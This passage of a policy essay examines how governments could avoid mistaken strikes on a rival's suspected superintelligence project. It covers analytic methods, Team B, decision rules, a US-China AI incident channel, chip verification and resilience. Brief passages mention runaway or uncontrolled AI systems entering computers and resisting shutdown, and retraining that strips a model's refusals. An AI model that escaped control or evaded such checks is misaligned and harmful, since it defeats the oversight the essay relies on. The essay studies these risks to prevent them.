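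Suppose American satellites find a huge data centre in western China that no company has announced:

| Evidence | Secret superintelligence project | Commercial cloud service | Local government scheme with few customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large buildings and cooling equipment | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Smuggled American chips | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Soldiers guard the site | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
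| Power use stays low for months | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
| No known AI researcher works there | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Number of conflicts | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An analyst who suspected a secret project could list three facts that support it, but two of them fit every explanation equally well, so they don't help in choosing between explanations. The local government scheme ranks first. However, the last row is weak evidence because researchers could run the computers from another city, and without that row the secret project ties with the local scheme. Heuer told analysts to look for such weak points and to name future observations that would change their minds. A rise in power use would be the most useful observation here.

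If power use did rise, the secret project and the cloud service would have one conflict each and the local scheme two. That tie would not imply an even chance of a secret project, because the grid leaves out the base rate. If the evidence really favoured neither explanation, and commercial sites were 30 times as common as secret superintelligence projects, this site would still be 30 times as likely to be commercial.

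Experiments on the method have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave professionals a complex case to analyse. The method reduced the tendency to favour a first idea, but only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami studied 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom had just been trained in the method. The trained analysts were better at recognising useful information, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained analysts'. In 2019, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported that trained analysts did not follow all the steps.

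Mandel and his colleagues found that a simple calculation helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. An agency could fill in the grid to find missing evidence, then combine probabilities that several people have estimated separately.

### Numbers and accuracy

Words such as "likely" hide disagreement about probability. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

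In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. Some officials worry about the opposite effect, that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to gamble. But when the participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. This suggests that leaders deciding on a strike should get probabilities as numbers, from people whose past accuracy has been checked.

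David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The analysts were very good at telling which events would happen and which would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was expressing more doubt than their record justified, especially on the harder questions and the ones that mattered most for policy.

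This is a useful correction to a history mostly of failures, but it is hard to apply to superintelligence. The Canadian analysts could learn from their results because the events they forecast later either happened or did not. An agency could practise similarly on AI by forecasting a Chinese company's next test scores or release date. But even a good record on such questions would not show that its analysts could recognise a secret project of a kind nobody has seen.

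### Red teams and Team B

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or judgement. Its members may argue a view they do not hold, which seems to make their criticism less effective. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups thought more productively when one member really disagreed than when somebody played devil's advocate.

Real disagreement can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, gave panels of outsiders the same secret information as the agency's analysts and let them challenge the analysts' views on Soviet strategic forces. The critics had a fair complaint, because the agencies had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s. The most influential panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. By its own account, its members were already known for a "more somber view" of the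 Soviet threat.

Team B accused the CIA of mirror-imaging and concluded that the Soviets wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Anne Hessing Cahn, in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), puts the real number at 235. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, judged that nearly all of Team B's specific corrections were wrong and that the mistakes always made the threat look larger.

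Pipes's defenders say he was right that the CIA paid too little attention to Soviet military doctrine, and Soviet officers did plan seriously for nuclear war. But that did not make the weapons forecasts more accurate. The exercise had no third panel of people who thought the CIA was too alarmist. Its conclusions leaked to the press, and the agencies' own estimate that year was gloomier than previous ones.

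A review of a rival's AI project could easily go the same way, because the available outsiders include company executives who gain when people believe there is a race. It would be safer to choose reviewers who disagree with each other and have them write down predictions that can be scored later.

### Rules for the decision

Better analysis will not help if leaders act before they have seen it, so some safeguards have to govern the decision itself.

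Independent confirmation of a warning could help prevent a mistaken strike. NORAD's officers needed warnings from two kinds of sensor before they would believe an attack was real, and a second independent warning about an AI project could raise the chance that it is real from 15.5% to 62%. A case from 2026 shows what can happen without such a check. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had prepared the report with AI and misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which retells a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst had used a chatbot and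 that officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due to start.

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, credits a senior analyst with stopping the operation after aircraft had taken off. The analyst had reread the report and said it was completely unfounded. A rule could have required that second review before anyone gave the order to prepare.

A rule could require the main dissents to appear on the first page of any paper that proposes a strike, so that the leader sees them. Colin Powell apparently repeated Curveball's claims about mobile factories to the United Nations without knowing that CIA officers distrusted the source. In 2011, by contrast, President Obama heard his advisers disagree about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a certain compound in Pakistan. Their estimates of the probability ran from about 40%, from a red team, to 95%.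 Obama said that the odds were no better than a coin toss, and approved the raid. Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome cannot show whose estimate was best. Friedman and Zeckhauser later argued that the advisers should also have combined their estimates into one figure, since a president has no good way to do this in a meeting.

A government can take reversible steps before it damages anything, such as collecting more intelligence, questioning the rival and protecting its own networks. Hendrycks and Khoja want a similar ladder, on which each step signals more discomfort than the last. They also think a state would give "ample confirmation" of hostile intentions if it strengthened its project's defences and dismissed demands for openness. Iraq is a reason to doubt this, because Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors for years after he had destroyed his weapons. A government that took each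 refusal as proof of hostility would escalate just as fast against a harmless project as against a dangerous one.

Before any crisis, leaders could set a standard of proof for attacking, specifying how likely a threat must be and which agencies must agree. This would make it harder for them to justify a strike they already want by later citing a frightening enough possible loss. President George W. Bush applied such a standard in 2007, when Israel asked him to bomb a building at al-Kibar in Syria. American agencies had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies said it was a weapons programme.

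Israel bombed the building that September. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor, so Bush's standard may have been too strict. His restraint also did not stop Israel from attacking. If several states fear the same AI project, the one with the lowest standard will decide whether there is an attack.

A published threshold could help a rival stay just below it. Leaders could instead write the threshold down in secret and show it to a few members of the legislature, who would notice if the leaders changed it during a crisis.

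### If there is no time

David Abecassis of MIRI objects that automated research could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving a rival no time to respond. A government that expected this might think that any rule requiring it to check its evidence before a strike would make it lose.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years. They add that if full automation proves too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier red line. No such inspections exist yet.

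The objection that checking takes too long is strong only if a jump in AI capability leaves time to attack but not to check first. If the jump took only a few days, the first solid report of it would probably reach a foreign leader too late for a useful attack, whatever the decision rules were. If it took many months, a few weeks of checking would make little difference. Governments can narrow the range in between by preparing in advance, as NORAD did. Its officers could reject a false warning within minutes because they already knew whom to call and what to compare. Nobody knows how long a jump would take, so the objection cannot be dismissed, but it supports faster checks more than it supports having none.

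### The incident channel

Sometimes the rival can explain an alarming event directly. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the subject AI rather than super intelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

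Huxiu suggests that the near-boarding of the Chinese ship led to the channel, because CNN revealed the incident a week before the channel was announced. The timing is weak evidence, because the two leaders had already told their officials in May to arrange further talks on AI. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel.

The public knows little about how the channel will work. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side, said in November that it would let each country alert the other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. A second EconoTimes article, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due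 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, says it is also unclear who will staff the channel, which incidents each country must report, and what either side should do after an alert. Huxiu adds that China had not named an office to answer the channel, and raises the concern that the United States might decide alone what counts as a serious incident.

According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen and discussed superintelligence without going into what the word meant. The US had tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China just before the meeting.

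Earlier channels between the United States and China have a mixed record. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister did not take a call from his American counterpart. Zhao, an expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), says that Beijing usually prefers private, direct contact when it really fears escalation, so the unanswered call may mean that it was not very afraid. The two countries also held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, as the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese included political and foreign policy officials. Those talks ended with the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

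Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the regular US-China military talks on safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are frequent, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Even so, the maritime talks are fragile. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

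Washington and Beijing already have a leaders' hotline and a telephone link between their defence ministries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that a separate AI channel would be faster and put technically trained people on both ends, with procedures agreed in advance. Such a channel would matter most for false alarms about an attack. Lawfare gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the US military would want to tell China quickly that nobody had ordered the drone's actions.

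Such a message would be more believable if it came with evidence, such as the instructions a runaway model had received and a list of the computers it had entered. The channel would help much less with fears of a breakthrough, because a government would deny having a secret superintelligence project whether or not it had one.

### Verification

The other side would need to verify a denial to judge it. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by researchers at two AI policy institutes, says a worried rival would want to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about are not dangerous to it and that no others exist.

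Engineers have proposed several ways to check chips and data centres:

- **Location.** A chip could answer coded messages from trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in California within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it and cannot be in China.
- **Use.** In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would compare the two.
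- **Sampling.** Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a laboratory secretly used 1% of its chips for forbidden work, a random check of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

These methods could work well for declared chips, but they would not find an undeclared data centre. Smuggled chips and chips made before the rules would lack the necessary features. Even known models are hard to verify, because anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to do what it previously refused. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that chips able to enforce detailed limits on their own use could take several years to develop.

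Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) describes a political problem that better engineering would not remove. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they help an enemy attack it. If proving compliance would reveal too much, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off without an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

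Iraq is the clearest case. American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, which also protected him from coups. In December 1998, after the inspectors left, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Saddam was hiding old violations, but he also had a sound reason to fear inspectors. Iran now refuses monitoring while under threat of attack.

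AI inspections would likewise expose both secrets and targets. A state could tolerate more openness if its data centres were hard to sabotage. But under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja discourage states from protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as an escalation, and states have more to lose from inspections when their projects are easier to destroy. Devices that give inspectors only a yes or no answer could help protect secrets, but they would not hide where a data centre is.

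### Lowering a rival's fear

A government that correctly judges the progress of a rival's project might still attack it, because it fears what the rival will do with the result. Hendrycks and Khoja think promises are useless here, and say that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* looks for ways the United States could make such promises believable.

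Spending money would not show China that the United States is peaceful. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 5 to a peaceful United States but 25 to an aggressive one, which also expects to dominate its rivals later. Both would pay 4 to reassure China, but only the aggressive one would pay 10, so a larger sacrifice would not be better evidence of peaceful aims.

Public promises are somewhat better, because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But a state that had become all-powerful might not need a good reputation. A valuable deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word would help more. If it expected to gain 20 units by dominating China, for example, a deposit worth more than 20 would remove the temptation. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and it might still seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer. A promise also gives little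 assurance about what the next president will do.

The strongest guarantee would be to make abuse impossible, for example with AI systems that always refuse to help overthrow another state. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that looks harmless could still contribute to research that leads to new weapons or help build a successor without the restriction. A developer could take the weaker step of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how it wants its models to behave. China would see this as a sign of American intentions, though an easily reversed one.

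These obstacles look worst if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. China may well doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it and whether it would use it to destroy Chinese independence. If China gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of disaster would be 12.5%. In the earlier example, an attack made sense if that chance was above 10%. Reassurance that lowered only the last figure from 50% to 25% would reduce the total to about 6%, which is below the threshold, even if China still distrusted the United States.

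Diplomacy alone probably cannot make American promises believable, because a government can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean. But American officials can use it to learn whether their other efforts are working. Otherwise, they might not discover that nobody believed their promises until the attack came.

### Depending less on the estimate

A government can also prepare so that a wrong estimate does less harm. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack means to survive it and respond afterwards, rather than launch on a warning that may be false. Karl Mueller, who warned that leaders may attack over imagined progress, and a RAND colleague apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's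 AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Under the strike threshold formula, resilience on both sides could help prevent a mistaken strike by raising the confidence that China would need before attacking. If the United States kept copies of its models and spread its computers over more sites, a Chinese attack might have a 25% chance of working instead of 50%. If China had better defences, the harm it suffered from an American breakthrough might fall from 20 to 10 in the formula. Together, these changes would raise the confidence needed for a strike from 10% to 40%, so a single warning that left China 15.5% confident would no longer be enough to justify one. Good defences would also limit the harm from a false negative, which stricter standards of proof cannot do.

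The United States had a similar option during the missile gap, when dispersing bombers and putting missiles on submarines made sense whether or not the Soviet missiles existed.

This will not reassure those who expect superintelligence to overcome any defence, because they think the loss would still be enormous. A rival might also see a well-protected AI industry as preparation for a bid for dominance, the reaction that Hendrycks and Khoja want to avoid. And the strategy does less for a government that mainly fears a rival losing control of its AI, because backup copies and scattered data centres would make an uncontrolled AI harder for anyone to shut down.
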